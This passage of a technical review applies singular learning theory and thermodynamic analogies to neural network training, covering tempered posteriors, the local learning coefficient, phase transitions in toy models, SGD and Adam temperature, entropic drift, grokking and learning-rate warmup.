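With β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and as β goes to zero only the prior φ remains. Since n and β appear only as a product, raising β at a fixed sample size has almost the same effect as collecting more data, except that new data would also change Lₙ a little. The free energy of a phase becomes nβL + λ log(nβ), and the critical sample size becomes a critical value of nβ. The temperature is T = 1/(nβ), so cooling shifts probability toward solutions with lower loss and higher LLC, just as more data does.

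The average loss at a given temperature follows from the volume law. If the volume of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε grows as ε^λ, then the volume with an excess close to u is proportional to u^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−u/T), so the excess loss has a density proportional to

u^(λ−1) exp(−u/T)

This is a gamma distribution with mean λT and variance λT². Within one phase, then,

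average loss = L + λT

apart from a small correction when the multiplicity exceeds 1. Physicists call the energy a system gains per degree of warming its heat capacity. If the loss is the energy, the heat capacity of a phase is its LLC. A direction in which the loss is quadratic has λ = 1/2 and contributes T/2, whatever its curvature. Lau and colleagues' estimator of the LLC uses the same relation in reverse: it samples weights near a checkpoint at a known temperature and divides their average excess loss by T.

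If the posterior moves from phase A to phase B at a critical temperature T_c, the average loss falls at that point by

ΔL − Δλ T_c

The subtraction arises because B has a higher LLC and therefore more thermal loss at the same temperature. On a plot of loss against temperature, a phase appears as a line of slope λ and a transition as a jump between two such lines. A plot of loss against training steps does not distinguish the two, because a schedule that lowers the temperature quickly makes even the smooth change within a phase look sudden.

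### Cooling the pentagon

The polygons of Chen and colleagues show that cooling within one phase can lower the loss about as much as a transition between phases. Suppose their losses, 0.06874 for the pentagon (λ = 7) and 0.04819 for the hexagon (λ = 8.5), are the negative log-likelihoods in the exponent. (With the factor ½ that belongs in the likelihood, a temperature T would correspond to 2/T examples instead of 1/T.) At T = 0.004, a network in the pentagon phase has an average loss of 0.06874 + 7 × 0.004 = 0.0967. Cooling it to T = 0.001 lowers the average loss to 0.0757 while the network stays in the pentagon phase. This drop of 0.021 is slightly larger than the 0.0206 difference between the pentagon and hexagon losses.

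A run that equilibrates, meaning that it always has time to reach the posterior's current balance between the two phases, ends in a different phase. With the prior term that Chen and colleagues include, the favoured phase switches from the pentagon to the hexagon as T falls below T_c = 1/601, or about 0.00166. The odds favour the pentagon by about 360 to 1 at T = 0.004 and the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1 at T = 0.001.

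| Run | Average loss at T = 0.004 | Average loss at T = 0.001 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped in the pentagon | 0.097 | 0.076 | 0.021 |
| Equilibrates between pentagon and hexagon | 0.097 | 0.057 | 0.040 |

In the equilibrating run, the loss falls by 0.016 as the pentagon cools to T_c, by 0.018 at the transition, and by 0.006 as the hexagon cools further. Smooth cooling accounts for more than half of the total drop even in this run.

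In such a small model the jump is also gradual. As T falls from 0.0021 to 0.0014, the odds shift from 9 to 1 for the pentagon to 9 to 1 for the hexagon, and the loss falls steeply but continuously. The transition therefore shows up as a peak in the heat capacity. At even odds, the heat capacity is the average of the two LLCs plus (J/2T_c)², where J is the size of the jump. For the polygons this is 7.75 + 29, or about 37, compared with 7 on the hot side and 8.5 on the cold side.

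This example relies on several approximations. At T = 0.004, the thermal loss of 0.028 is larger than the gap between the polygons, so the weights move outside the region where the pentagon's volume law is reliable. Chen and colleagues could classify their posterior samples less and less reliably below about 400 training examples, which corresponds to temperatures above 0.0025. The example also leaves out all other phases. Chen and colleagues estimate that a variant of the square gives way to the pentagon only at about 380 training examples, so a run that equilibrated among all the phases would start in that square and go through two transitions. The calculation is more reliable below T = 0.002, where the loss of a run trapped in the pentagon still falls by 0.007 for every 0.001 of cooling.

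### Peaks in sampled posteriors

Some researchers have looked for such peaks by sampling tempered posteriors directly. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, starts from an identity that holds for any quantity f computed from the weights:

d E[f] / dβ = Cov(f, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the whole dataset, and the average and covariance are over the tempered posterior. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of ℓ, which produces the covariance. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of f and ℓ, so f can change quickly with temperature only where f or ℓ fluctuates strongly. Plummer therefore tracks a *susceptibility*, β Var(f), and looks for its maximum.

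Plummer did this for three singular models, sampling each over several orders of magnitude of β. One was a mixture of two bell curves with opposite means ±μ, with |μ| as the tracked quantity. The susceptibility peaked between the temperatures at which the posterior spread over the symmetric arrangements and those at which it settled on one. Another was reduced-rank regression, a linear regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank. Its susceptibility peaked about where the second singular value of that matrix collapsed toward zero. The last was a network with ten hidden units that learned to imitate another network. If sⱼ is the product of the sizes of unit j's incoming and outgoing weights, the effective number of active units is

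(Σⱼ sⱼ)² / Σⱼ sⱼ²

This number fell on cooling, and its susceptibility had a pronounced peak where the samples disagreed about how many units were active.

Cooling made the solution simpler in both the regression and the network, whereas the free energy formula predicts that complexity rises as the temperature falls. This is probably because the hottest posteriors in these experiments are close to the prior. Under a broad prior, every unit stays active until the data are weighted heavily enough to switch off the unnecessary ones, and the formula does not apply at such temperatures.

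A peak in susceptibility also does not require two phases. Take a single weight w with a standard normal prior and the log-likelihood −½nw². The tempered posterior is a single bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/(1 + nβ), and the susceptibility of w² is

2β / (1 + nβ)²

This has a clear maximum at β = 1/n, where the only change is that the data begin to outweigh the prior. Two separate humps in the distribution of the loss would be better evidence of competing phases. For the polygons at T_c, the humps would lie about four standard deviations apart.

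In *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, Plummer (2026) tempered a two-component mixture and a rank-2 regression, each with 200 training examples, at values of β between 0.25 and 2. Fluctuations in the log-likelihood, in how the mixture divided up its data, and in the effective rank all declined smoothly as β rose, with no peak. This is unsurprising, since the temperatures spanned only a factor of eight and the fitted rank equalled the true one, which left no surplus rank to collapse.

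That paper identifies the specific heat with Watanabe's *singular fluctuation* ν, which would conflict with reading λ as the heat capacity. The identification depends on equating the variance of the total log-likelihood with the sum of the individual examples' variances. These differ because the log-likelihoods of different examples are correlated as the weights vary. In a classical model with d parameters, the variance of the total is d/2, which equals λ, while the sum is d.

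### Does SGD have a temperature?

In a quadratic direction of curvature a, a posterior at temperature T has variance T/a. SGD with small steps and gradient noise of variance σ² settles at a variance of ησ²/2a. The two agree if

T = ησ²/2

If the noise is the same in every direction and everywhere in weight space, the thermal loss of ησ²/4 per direction equals the T/2 expected of a posterior, and lowering η cools that posterior. Enlarging the minibatch should have the same effect, since it reduces σ². *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) makes this point, but notes that real minibatch noise usually depends on both direction and position.

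For the GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues, their formula for sign descent and their noise estimate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ imply T ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ at the peak learning rate, or an nβ of about 38 million. The network trained on about 4.9 billion tokens in total, so at that temperature the weights were spread as widely as those of a posterior with less than 1 per cent of the data. Decaying the rate from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ would raise nβ twelvefold, to about 460 million. On this rough reading, the decay could cause any transition whose critical nβ lies between those two values.

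Other measurements do not support a simple proportionality between temperature and learning rate. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 28 constant learning rates, keeping the length of the weight vector fixed. Once the loss had levelled off, they measured its average U and estimated the entropy S, which measures how widely the weights were spread. They defined the temperature as T = dU/dS. This definition agrees with the theory, in which U rises as λT and S as λ log T within one phase, so that dU/dS equals T. In a network too small to fit all its training images, the measured temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate, approximately as a power law.

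This definition makes every measured state minimize U − TS, so the test was whether a single, steadily rising function T(η) existed. It did, over the range where the loss levelled off. But if T is proportional to a power of η other than one, the plot of a single phase's loss against η is curved, and a bend in it does not show that the solution changed. The straight line for GPT-2 suggests that its temperature was nearly proportional to η at the larger final learning rates.

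A larger network, which could fit every training image, behaved differently at low learning rates. Its temperature fell toward zero during training even though η stayed constant, because each example's gradient vanishes at a solution that fits every example perfectly, and so the minibatch noise vanishes too. Lowering the rate past a threshold therefore changed the network's behaviour abruptly, from fluctuating at a steady loss to converging on a minimum. The vanishing noise can explain this change without a switch between competing phases. Language models that see each token only once are more like the small network, because they cannot predict every token with certainty.

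Weight decay, the steady pull of the weights toward zero, further complicates matters in networks with normalization layers. In such networks the output does not depend on the length r of many weight vectors, and the temperature that governs their direction is ησ²/2r². Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, derive the length at which weight decay and noise balance. With α as the weight-decay coefficient and d as the number of weights, the temperature at that length is

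T = √(ηασ² / 2(d − 1))

Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold would then lower the temperature only tenfold, provided the length has time to adjust. The adjustment takes roughly 1/(4ηα) steps, or 5,000 for η = 0.1 and α = 0.0005. If the learning rate decays much faster than that, the length stays almost unchanged and the temperature falls the full hundredfold. The same final learning rate can therefore correspond to quite different temperatures. In a narrow ResNet-18 with about 44,000 weights, the noise σ² also depended on the settings. At the strong weight decay of 0.1, the temperature calculated from the measured noise fell as η rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again.

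### Different temperatures in different directions

When the noise differs between directions, each direction has its own temperature ησᵢ²/2, and the thermal loss is (η/4)Σσᵢ². The slope of the loss no longer measures λ. For example, in the least-squares problem of Colomban, Bach and Schaipp, multiplying all the inputs by ten makes the slope a hundred times steeper but doesn't change λ.

The odds between phases also change. The ideal-gas analysis by Sadrtdinov and colleagues draws on an earlier result that SGD with uneven noise settles into a distribution proportional to exp(−Φ(w)/T₀), where T₀ is proportional to η. Φ depends on both the loss and the noise, and an explicit formula for it is known only in special cases. Because the odds depend on Φ instead of the loss, a phase with lower loss but noisier gradients could be less likely than another phase at a temperature where the Bayesian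 formula would make it more likely.

Adam narrows the differences between directions. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) approximates Adam's motion by a drift down the slope and a random component, with the same preconditioner acting on both, plus a remainder. If noise dominates a weight's gradient, the preconditioner is about 1/σ, so the weight effectively has the learning rate η/σ. Substituting this into T = ησ²/2 gives

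T ≈ ησ/2

Directions whose noise variances differ by a factor of 100 then differ in temperature by only a factor of 10. To sample the posterior exactly, the variance of the update's random component would have to scale with the preconditioner, but in Adam it scales with the preconditioner's square.

The adaptive average can also prevent Adam from having a posterior-like equilibrium. *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam* (2026) studies an idealized, continuous-time version of Adam. If flipping the sign of the weights leaves the loss unchanged, it also leaves a posterior of the form exp(−L/T) unchanged. For one class of loss functions, the paper proves that noisy Adam has no stationary distribution with this symmetry. Temperature is therefore a looser analogy for Adam than for SGD, even if the thermal loss is proportional to η in both.

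### Too little time to cross

Even an optimizer with the right equilibrium needs time to reach it. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes SGD with Gaussian noise of unit variance, for which T = η/2. One of its test functions sums copies of (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, which has a shallow well near x = 0.96 and a deeper one near x = −1.04. To leave the shallow well, the weight must climb a barrier of height E ≈ 0.72. The waiting time grows roughly as exp(E/T), a factor of about 1,300 at η = 0.2, 1.7 million at η = 0.1 and 3 trillion at η = 0.05. Halving the learning rate squares this factor but only doubles the time the weight needs to settle within its well. A decay can therefore easily be long enough for the smooth fall of λT but far too short for the weight to jump to the deeper well.

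Ozgul and colleagues prove that a slow decay can overcome this problem for functions that split into small independent blocks. With a constant rate small enough to end near the global minimum, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the dimension. With a gradual decay it grows only polynomially, because the weights move into the right wells while the rate is high and crossing is easy. The proof also assumes that SGD at each fixed rate approaches equilibrium about as efficiently as its continuous-time counterpart. In 400 dimensions, starting near the wrong minimum, the decaying runs on the double-well function needed a median of about 8 million updates.

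The result does not carry over directly to transitions between phases with different LLCs. Both wells of the test function are quadratic at the bottom, so they have the same λ, and the deeper well is already more probable at high temperature. With the polygons, the wrong phase is more probable at high temperature, and the hexagon becomes more probable only below T_c, by which time crossing between phases has slowed down.

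Ignoring constant factors, a run that spends N steps at temperature T can cross barriers about T log N high. At the polygons' critical temperature, this height is 0.011 for a thousand steps and 0.023 for a million, so a decay a thousand times longer only doubles it. A high barrier could explain why Chen and colleagues' SGD runs never left the pentagon for the hexagon. Their posterior sampler had an easier task because its six chains started from random points and didn't have to pass through the pentagon first. *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* (2026), which studies a loss used to train networks to match related pairs of inputs, proves more generally that sufficiently slow cooling reaches the global minimum, while fast schedules can fail to reach it.

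Some transitions may have no barrier in the loss. In Li, Wei and Ma's experiments with patched images, the obstacle seems to have been the noise itself, so cooling made it easier for the network to learn the patch. Of the cases known from real images, this one comes closest to a transition caused by cooling. But no one has yet measured a temperature at which the two solutions have equal free energy, and testing whether the change reverses near the same temperature would require reheating the network.

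## Moving along a valley versus switching between solutions

Cooling changes how widely the weights spread around a solution. Training also moves the weights from place to place in several ways. They may *descend* along the sloping floor of a river valley. They may *drift* through a set of weight settings that all have the same loss, pushed by gradient noise or weight decay. Or they may *switch*, leaving the neighbourhood of one singular solution and settling near another, as when the arrows in the toy model of Chen and colleagues changed from a square to a pentagon. Only a switch changes the solution, but any of these motions can bend a curve of loss or estimated LLC.

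### What each motion changes

The loss falls faster where the valley floor is steeper, so a change in slope can bend the loss curve without a switch between solutions. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is not defined on such a slope, because no point on it is a local minimum. However, the number of steep directions stays the same under the river-valley assumptions of Wen and colleagues.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives a minimal example of drift. The network ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trains on one data point, x₁ = x₂ = 1 with target 2, so every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 has zero loss. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reach about (0, 2) within ten steps, where the network doubles its second input. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay pulls the weights along the line to (1, 1), the point nearest the origin, where the network adds its two inputs correctly. The training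 loss barely changes, but the error on new inputs disappears. The LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the line, because the loss is quadratic across the line and flat along it.

| | Descent along a river | Drift along an equal-loss set | Switch between solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls, quickly where the floor is steep | Nearly constant | Usually drops, but stays level if both solutions fit equally well |
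| LLC | Undefined on the slope | Constant, except at singular points | Usually changes |
| Weights | Move steadily downstream | Move slowly, sometimes far | Settle in a new neighbourhood |
| Computed function | Changes gradually | Unchanged on perfectly fitted training data, but may change elsewhere | Changes in type |

The LLC can also stay the same across a switch. Chen and colleagues list a variant of the pentagon that has the same LLC as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss of 0.0618.

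A switch between solutions also does not require a jump over a barrier. Deep linear networks move from one saddle point to the next as they learn. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports experiments in which SGD noise changed the speed of learning but preserved this staged pattern.

### An LLC that changes while the function stays the same

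Drift can change the LLC if it leads to a singular point. Consider a network with three weights,

f(x) = u(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

and suppose that the correct output is always zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, the loss is

L = ½u²(w₁² + w₂²)

The loss is zero on the line w₁ = w₂ = 0 and on the plane u = 0. On the line, away from the plane, the loss is quadratic in both w₁ and w₂, so the LLC is 1. On the plane, the loss is quadratic in at most one direction, and the LLC is 1/2, including at the origin, where the line meets the plane.

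Weights that slide along the line from u = 1 to u = 0 therefore start with an LLC of 1 and end with an LLC of 1/2, while the loss stays at zero and the network outputs zero for every input. A sampling-based estimate would fall gradually along the way, because at a finite temperature very slight curvature has no detectable effect on the samples. So a falling LLC curve doesn't show that the network computes anything new.

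Such points are exceptional. The rank at a weight setting is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights alter the function. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) proves that if every weight setting that produces a given function has the model's full rank k, the learning coefficient is k/2. In the example, k is 2, but the rank falls when u reaches zero. If the target were any other linear function, u could not be zero at a perfect fit, so the LLC would be 1 at every point of the zero-loss set.

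### How noise pushes the weights along a valley

To see what drives such a drift, take the valley that Liu and colleagues analyze:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

Here x is the steep direction, y runs along the valley, c(y) is the height of the floor, and a(y) is the curvature of the walls. The gradient in the y direction is c′(y) + ½a′(y)x². If x bounces much faster than y moves, x² can be replaced by its average, which for SGD with small steps is ησ²/2a. The average force on y is then

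−c′(y) − (ησ²/4) · a′(y)/a(y)

The second term is an *entropic force*. It points toward smaller a, where the valley is wider, and on a level floor it is the only average force. It exists even though the average thermal loss, ησ²/4, is the same everywhere along the valley, because each gradient is taken at the current x, and at a fixed x a wider valley has a lower loss. Once the weights move there, x spreads out further and the average loss returns to its former value.

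*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) derives the same force but loses a factor of ½ when differentiating the loss. Liu and colleagues also derive the force for sign descent. For both optimizers, it equals the thermal loss of the steep direction multiplied by −a′/a, the relative rate at which the valley widens.

The noise may depend on the curvature. With label noise (randomly corrupted targets), its variance can be proportional to a, so that σ² = αa. Substituting this into the SGD force gives −ηαa′/4, so SGD descends on a. For sign descent, whose thermal loss is proportional to σ, the same substitution gives descent on √a. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves the corresponding result for many dimensions and small learning rates: SGD reduces the sum of the Hessian's diagonal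 entries, while Adam reduces the sum of their square roots.

The two optimizers can therefore end up in different places on the same equal-loss set. Li, Wen and Lyu illustrate this with two weights whose zero-loss set is an ellipse tilted by 45 degrees. SGD moves to the tips, where the loss is flattest, and Adam stops closer to one of the coordinate axes. If the ellipse has semi-axes of 2 and 1, the curvature of the loss across it is 4 at the sides and 1 at the tips. The LLC is still 1/2 everywhere, because curvature affects only the constant in the volume law of Lau and colleagues.

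### How the learning rate sets the speed

SGD multiplies the force by η at every step, so the average movement is

Δy = −ηc′(y) − η²(σ²/4) · a′(y)/a(y)

Halving the learning rate η halves the speed of descent but cuts the speed of entropic drift to a quarter. Noise in the y direction also makes the weights wander at random, and this takes about as long as the drift to move them far. For very small η, *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) divides training into about 1/η steps to reach the set of minima and about 1/η² steps of movement along it.

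In the three-weight network, if noise acts only on w₁ and w₂, u² falls by about 2η²σ² per step. With σ = 0.1, going from u = 1 to near zero takes about 5,000 steps at η = 0.1 and about 20,000 at η = 0.05. The approximation fails near u = 0, where the curvature becomes so small that w₁ and w₂ no longer settle quickly. In Musat's example, the speed of drift due to weight decay is proportional to η times the weight-decay coefficient, so halving the learning rate only doubles the number of steps.

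Adam can drift much faster. On a level valley floor with no other noise, the gradient in the y direction is ½a′x², which always has the same sign. If x is normally distributed, the ratio of Adam's running average of this gradient to the square root of its running average of the squared gradient is about 1/√3, so the weight moves by about 0.58η per step, however small the gradient. If ordinary minibatch noise dominates the y gradient, the drift speed is again proportional to η². Adam's drift speed therefore depends on noise in the flat directions as well as the steep ones.

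Learning-rate decay slows entropic drift more than it slows descent. During a linear decay to zero, the weights travel half as far down a gently sloping floor as they would at the full rate, but drift only a third as far along a level one. The decay can even reverse the direction of motion. Suppose the floor falls at a constant slope b while the walls steepen so that a′/a = κ. The downstream force is b − ησ²κ/4, so the weights move upstream while η exceeds 4b/(σ²κ) and downstream once the decay brings it below that value. Liu and colleagues call the obstruction *entropic trapping*. When the weights escape it, the change could look like the onset of a new stage, even though only the learning rate has changed.

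### Evidence for drift in trained networks

Liu and colleagues looked for entropic forces in GPT-2-small. They trained it at main learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 for up to 5,000 steps, then brought every run to 0.0006 over another 3,000 steps. Because the final rates were equal, the thermal losses should have been about equal. When they plotted the final loss against the sum of the learning rates, the three sets of runs nearly coincided, as expected for descent along a sloping river. At the same sum, smaller rates gave slightly lower losses. They attribute this to a slightly narrowing valley, but the test covers only the early part of training, and other effects of large steps could also separate the curves.

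Di Carlo and colleagues found stronger forces in image classifiers. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and connected the solutions with curved, low-loss paths. These paths had no loss barrier, and the loss along them was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature of the loss rose sharply in the interior. They then placed networks on a path and trained them with SGD, moving the weights back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks returned to the flatter ends, even when the loss there was slightly higher.

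The return was faster with smaller minibatches and larger learning rates. Di Carlo and colleagues measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, so a network descending a slope would have returned equally fast at every rate. The extra speed at high rates is consistent with an entropic force proportional to η. Adam and SGD with momentum also returned faster than plain SGD. This need not conflict with Li, Wen and Lyu's finding that momentum doesn't change which solution is preferred, since momentum can speed up a drift without changing its direction.

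### Interpolating between checkpoints

Averaging the weights of two checkpoints in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture directly shows how loss changes between them. Wen and colleagues did this with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. One run kept the learning rate constant up to 25 billion tokens, while a second branched off at 20 billion and decayed the rate over the next 5 billion. Between the constant-rate checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss was lower in the middle than at either end. Between the start and end of the decay, it fell smoothly.

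Thermal loss explains both shapes. Suppose that the bounces at the two checkpoints are independent and that each adds a thermal loss H. A mixture with a share s of the later checkpoint then has the thermal loss

H[(1 − s)² + s²]

which equals H at both ends and H/2 in the middle. With the thermal loss of 0.066 that Liu and colleagues inferred for GPT-2-small, the dip would be about 0.033. If the later checkpoint has almost no thermal loss, only H(1 − s)² remains, and this falls all the way. Progress along the river tilts both curves downward toward the later checkpoint.

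The test suggests that the constant-rate checkpoints lie on opposite sides of a valley and that the decay moves the weights toward its floor, but it doesn't show that the network computes the same function at both ends. In Musat's example, every mixture of (0, 2) and (1, 1) fits the training example perfectly, yet the network adds correctly at only one end. The network could likewise acquire a new ability during a decay without crossing a barrier, while the loss falls smoothly.

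A loss barrier between two sets of weights does not show that they compute different functions. Take the network f(x) = w₁w₂x with the target f(x) = x and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function because the two sign changes cancel, but their midpoint outputs zero and has a loss of 0.5. Swapping hidden units in a larger network also preserves the function and can create a barrier. Curvature of the zero-loss set can create one too. For example, (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on the same curve of perfect solutions, but their midpoint has a loss of 0.16. Wen and colleagues compared checkpoints from one run or from a run and its branch, so swapped units are less of a concern than between independently trained networks.

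Searching for curved paths removes some false barriers, but the search often finds a path even between independently trained networks, so finding one is weak evidence about whether a switch took place. SGD also might not travel a path just because it has no loss barrier. Di Carlo and colleagues trained pairs of networks that shared their first k epochs and then saw the data in different orders. As k increased, the loss barrier on the straight line between the two networks disappeared before the bump in curvature did, so an entropic force could still keep them apart after the loss barrier was gone.

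### Grokking as a possible switch

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improves on it. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues argue in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the network switches from a memorizing region to a generalizing region that fits the training data about equally well. The generalizing region has the lower LLC. With equal losses there is no critical sample size, so they use the theory only to rank the regions and attribute the timing of the switch to the optimizer.

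Cullen and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo a prime p, in which a sum that reaches p wraps around to zero. In the main experiment p was 53 and the network was trained on 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible pairs. It had one layer of 1,024 hidden units, each of which squared its input. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 and ran the experiment across 100 random seeds. Accuracy on the training pairs reached its maximum almost at once. The estimated LLC, calculated using only the training data, rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed. The final LLC increased linearly with both p and the number of hidden units. Cullen and colleagues compare these trends rather than the absolute values, which depend on the sampler's settings.

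They also derive LLC formulas, but these do not show that the generalizing solution is simpler. For p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the memorizing formula gives at most 27,136 and the generalizing formula gives 80,896, which would make the generalizing solution more complex. The memorizing formula holds the first layer fixed and so leaves out most of the weights. The generalizing formula assumes a generic solution, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may have a lower LLC. The generic value cannot be right here, because the full addition table has only 53 × 2,809 = 148,877 outputs and the LLC is at most half of that, about 74,400, wherever the rank is constant.

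The same counting argument raises a difficulty for the switch. The training pairs have about 59,500 outputs, and the network has 162,816 weights. If small changes in the weights can alter all those outputs independently, the LLC of the training loss is half the number of outputs, about 29,800, whether the network has memorized or generalized. The LLC can fall below this value at a perfect fit only if the weights reach a singular point. Musat proves that for almost every choice of targets, the zero-loss set of a smooth, sufficiently large network has no such points, but the targets of modular addition are highly structured and could be an exception. Weight decay might, for example, bring the weights to a singular point by switching off some hidden units, much as u went to zero in the three-weight network.

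The estimate could also fall without any change in the LLC. Cullen and colleagues sampled at nβ = 30 and kept the samples near the checkpoint with a spring term of strength 5. In the usual form of the estimator, a direction of curvature a then contributes 15a/(30a + 5) instead of 1/2, so drift toward a flatter part of a smooth zero-loss set lowers the estimate. The estimated LLC and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues rose and fell together until the end of grokking, after which the estimate kept falling while the sum rose. So the estimate does not simply follow total curvature, though it could still reflect a few directions becoming steeper while many others flatten.

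Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, explain the delay by drift alone. They prove that under gradient flow (the limit of very small steps) with weak weight decay, the weights first reach a set of critical points and then move along it toward a smaller norm. The second stage begins after a time of about 1/α, where α is the weight-decay coefficient. They assume that the Hessian has constant rank on this set, which would keep the LLC constant. Musat found that weight updates in modular-addition networks were most closely aligned with the direction of decreasing norm while the networks were grokking. This suggests that drift produces the improvement, although drift could still carry the weights to a singular point.

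Much less is known about training dynamics away from perfect fits. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* leaves open whether singular structure also affects how SGD moves among near-minimizers, which are the more relevant case for language models.

Cullen and colleagues found that larger learning rates shortened the delay in grokking. This is expected under every candidate mechanism, but the mechanisms differ in how strongly the delay should depend on the learning rate η. For SGD with small steps, the number of steps is proportional to 1/η for drift due to weight decay and, if the noise itself stays the same, to 1/η² for entropic drift. For noise-driven escape over a barrier, it grows exponentially in 1/η. Measuring the delay over a wide range of learning rates, with the weight-decay coefficient held fixed, would help distinguish drift from a switch across a barrier.

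## What learning-rate warmup does to early training

Warmup usually takes up the first few hundred or few thousand steps of training, and many networks train badly without it. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 5,000 steps. The loss fell faster at first in the run without warmup, but a run that spent 5 per cent of its steps warming up soon overtook that run and stayed ahead for the rest of training.

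Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, attribute most of warmup's benefit to its effect on sharpness. In their experiments with SGD and Adam, warmup forced the network into flatter regions of the loss landscape, where it could tolerate a larger peak rate. An older explanation is that warmup compensates for Adam's running averages, which are unreliable at first because they are based on very little data. In either case, warmup also slows learning while the rate is low, and this alone can produce a plateau early in the training curve.

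### The summed learning rate as a clock

When the steps are small, the progress of gradient descent depends on the sum S of all the learning rates so far. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) calls this sum intrinsic time. In a linear warmup of W steps, the rate at step t is η_peak · t/W, so the sum grows as the square of the step:

S(t) ≈ η_peak t² / (2W) for t ≤ W

Suppose that some event, such as the drop in a deep linear network's loss when it learns a new component, needs a fixed sum S. At a constant peak rate it comes at step S/η_peak. With warmup it comes at

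t = √(2SW / η_peak)

if that falls inside the ramp, and at S/η_peak + W/2 otherwise. For a warmup of 2,000 steps, the two compare as follows:

| Step of the event at a constant peak rate | Step of the event with warmup |
|---|---|
| 10 | 200 |
| 90 | 600 |
| 250 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 |

Warmup never delays an event by more than half its own length, but it can delay the earliest events twentyfold.

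It can also create a plateau. Let the excess loss decay as exp(−S/S₀), which has no flat part. At a constant rate the loss falls fastest at the very first step. Under the ramp, the excess loss becomes

exp(−t² / 2τ²), with τ = √(W S₀ / η_peak)

which is half of a bell curve, flat at the top. If S₀ corresponds to 125 steps at the peak rate and W is 2,000, then τ is 500. After 100 steps the excess loss has fallen by only 2 per cent, compared with 55 per cent at the constant rate, and the steepest fall comes at step 500. Someone looking at this curve would see a plateau and then a drop. Plotting the same losses against S removes the plateau.

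Many studies of early training plot steps on a logarithmic axis, which exaggerates the effect. During the ramp, a change that unfolds over a hundredfold increase in S spans only a tenfold increase in steps, so it looks twice as steep as it would at a constant learning rate.

Tokens are another axis. They are proportional to steps at a constant batch size, but many large runs also increase the batch size. If the batch size grows linearly from near zero over the same W steps, the number of tokens grows as t², like S. The plateau then appears when plotted against steps but not against tokens. The optimizer state follows steps in this case. Xu (2026) points out in *Survey of Optimizers* that the number of tokens a running average covers changes with the batch size.

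Plotting the loss against S introduces a different distortion at the end of training. During a linear decay to zero, the learning rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining sum. If the thermal loss stays proportional to the learning rate, it follows the same square root, and the loss curve steepens until it is vertical at the end of the run. The summed learning rate therefore suits the early part of a run better than the decay.

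Some of what happens early in training depends on quantities other than S. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) splits the loss into a learning term that depends only on S and a noise term that depends on the whole schedule, because each step adds noise in proportion to η² and later steps gradually erase it. The speed of entropic drift is also proportional to η², so its progress depends on the sum of the squared learning rates, which grows as t³ inside the ramp. Doubling the warmup length would delay an event by a factor of 1.41 if it depends on descent and by 1.59 if it depends on entropic drift, provided it still falls inside the ramp. It would not delay an event that depends only on the number of examples seen.

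Changing the peak learning rate can be a misleading test because engineers often change the warmup with it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that the best warmup length rose in proportion to the peak rate between 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.0005 and 0.004). If the warmup length W is scaled this way, η_peak/W is the same in every run, so any event during the ramp occurs at the same step. The schedule could therefore entirely determine when a stage appears, even if the stage appears at the same step for every peak rate.

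### Why sharpness falls

Gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. As warmup raises η, this limit falls and the network has to move to flatter regions. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in many classification tasks. Warmup stabilized training as much as normalization layers or careful initialization did, and they concluded that all these methods help the network avoid or leave regions of high curvature.

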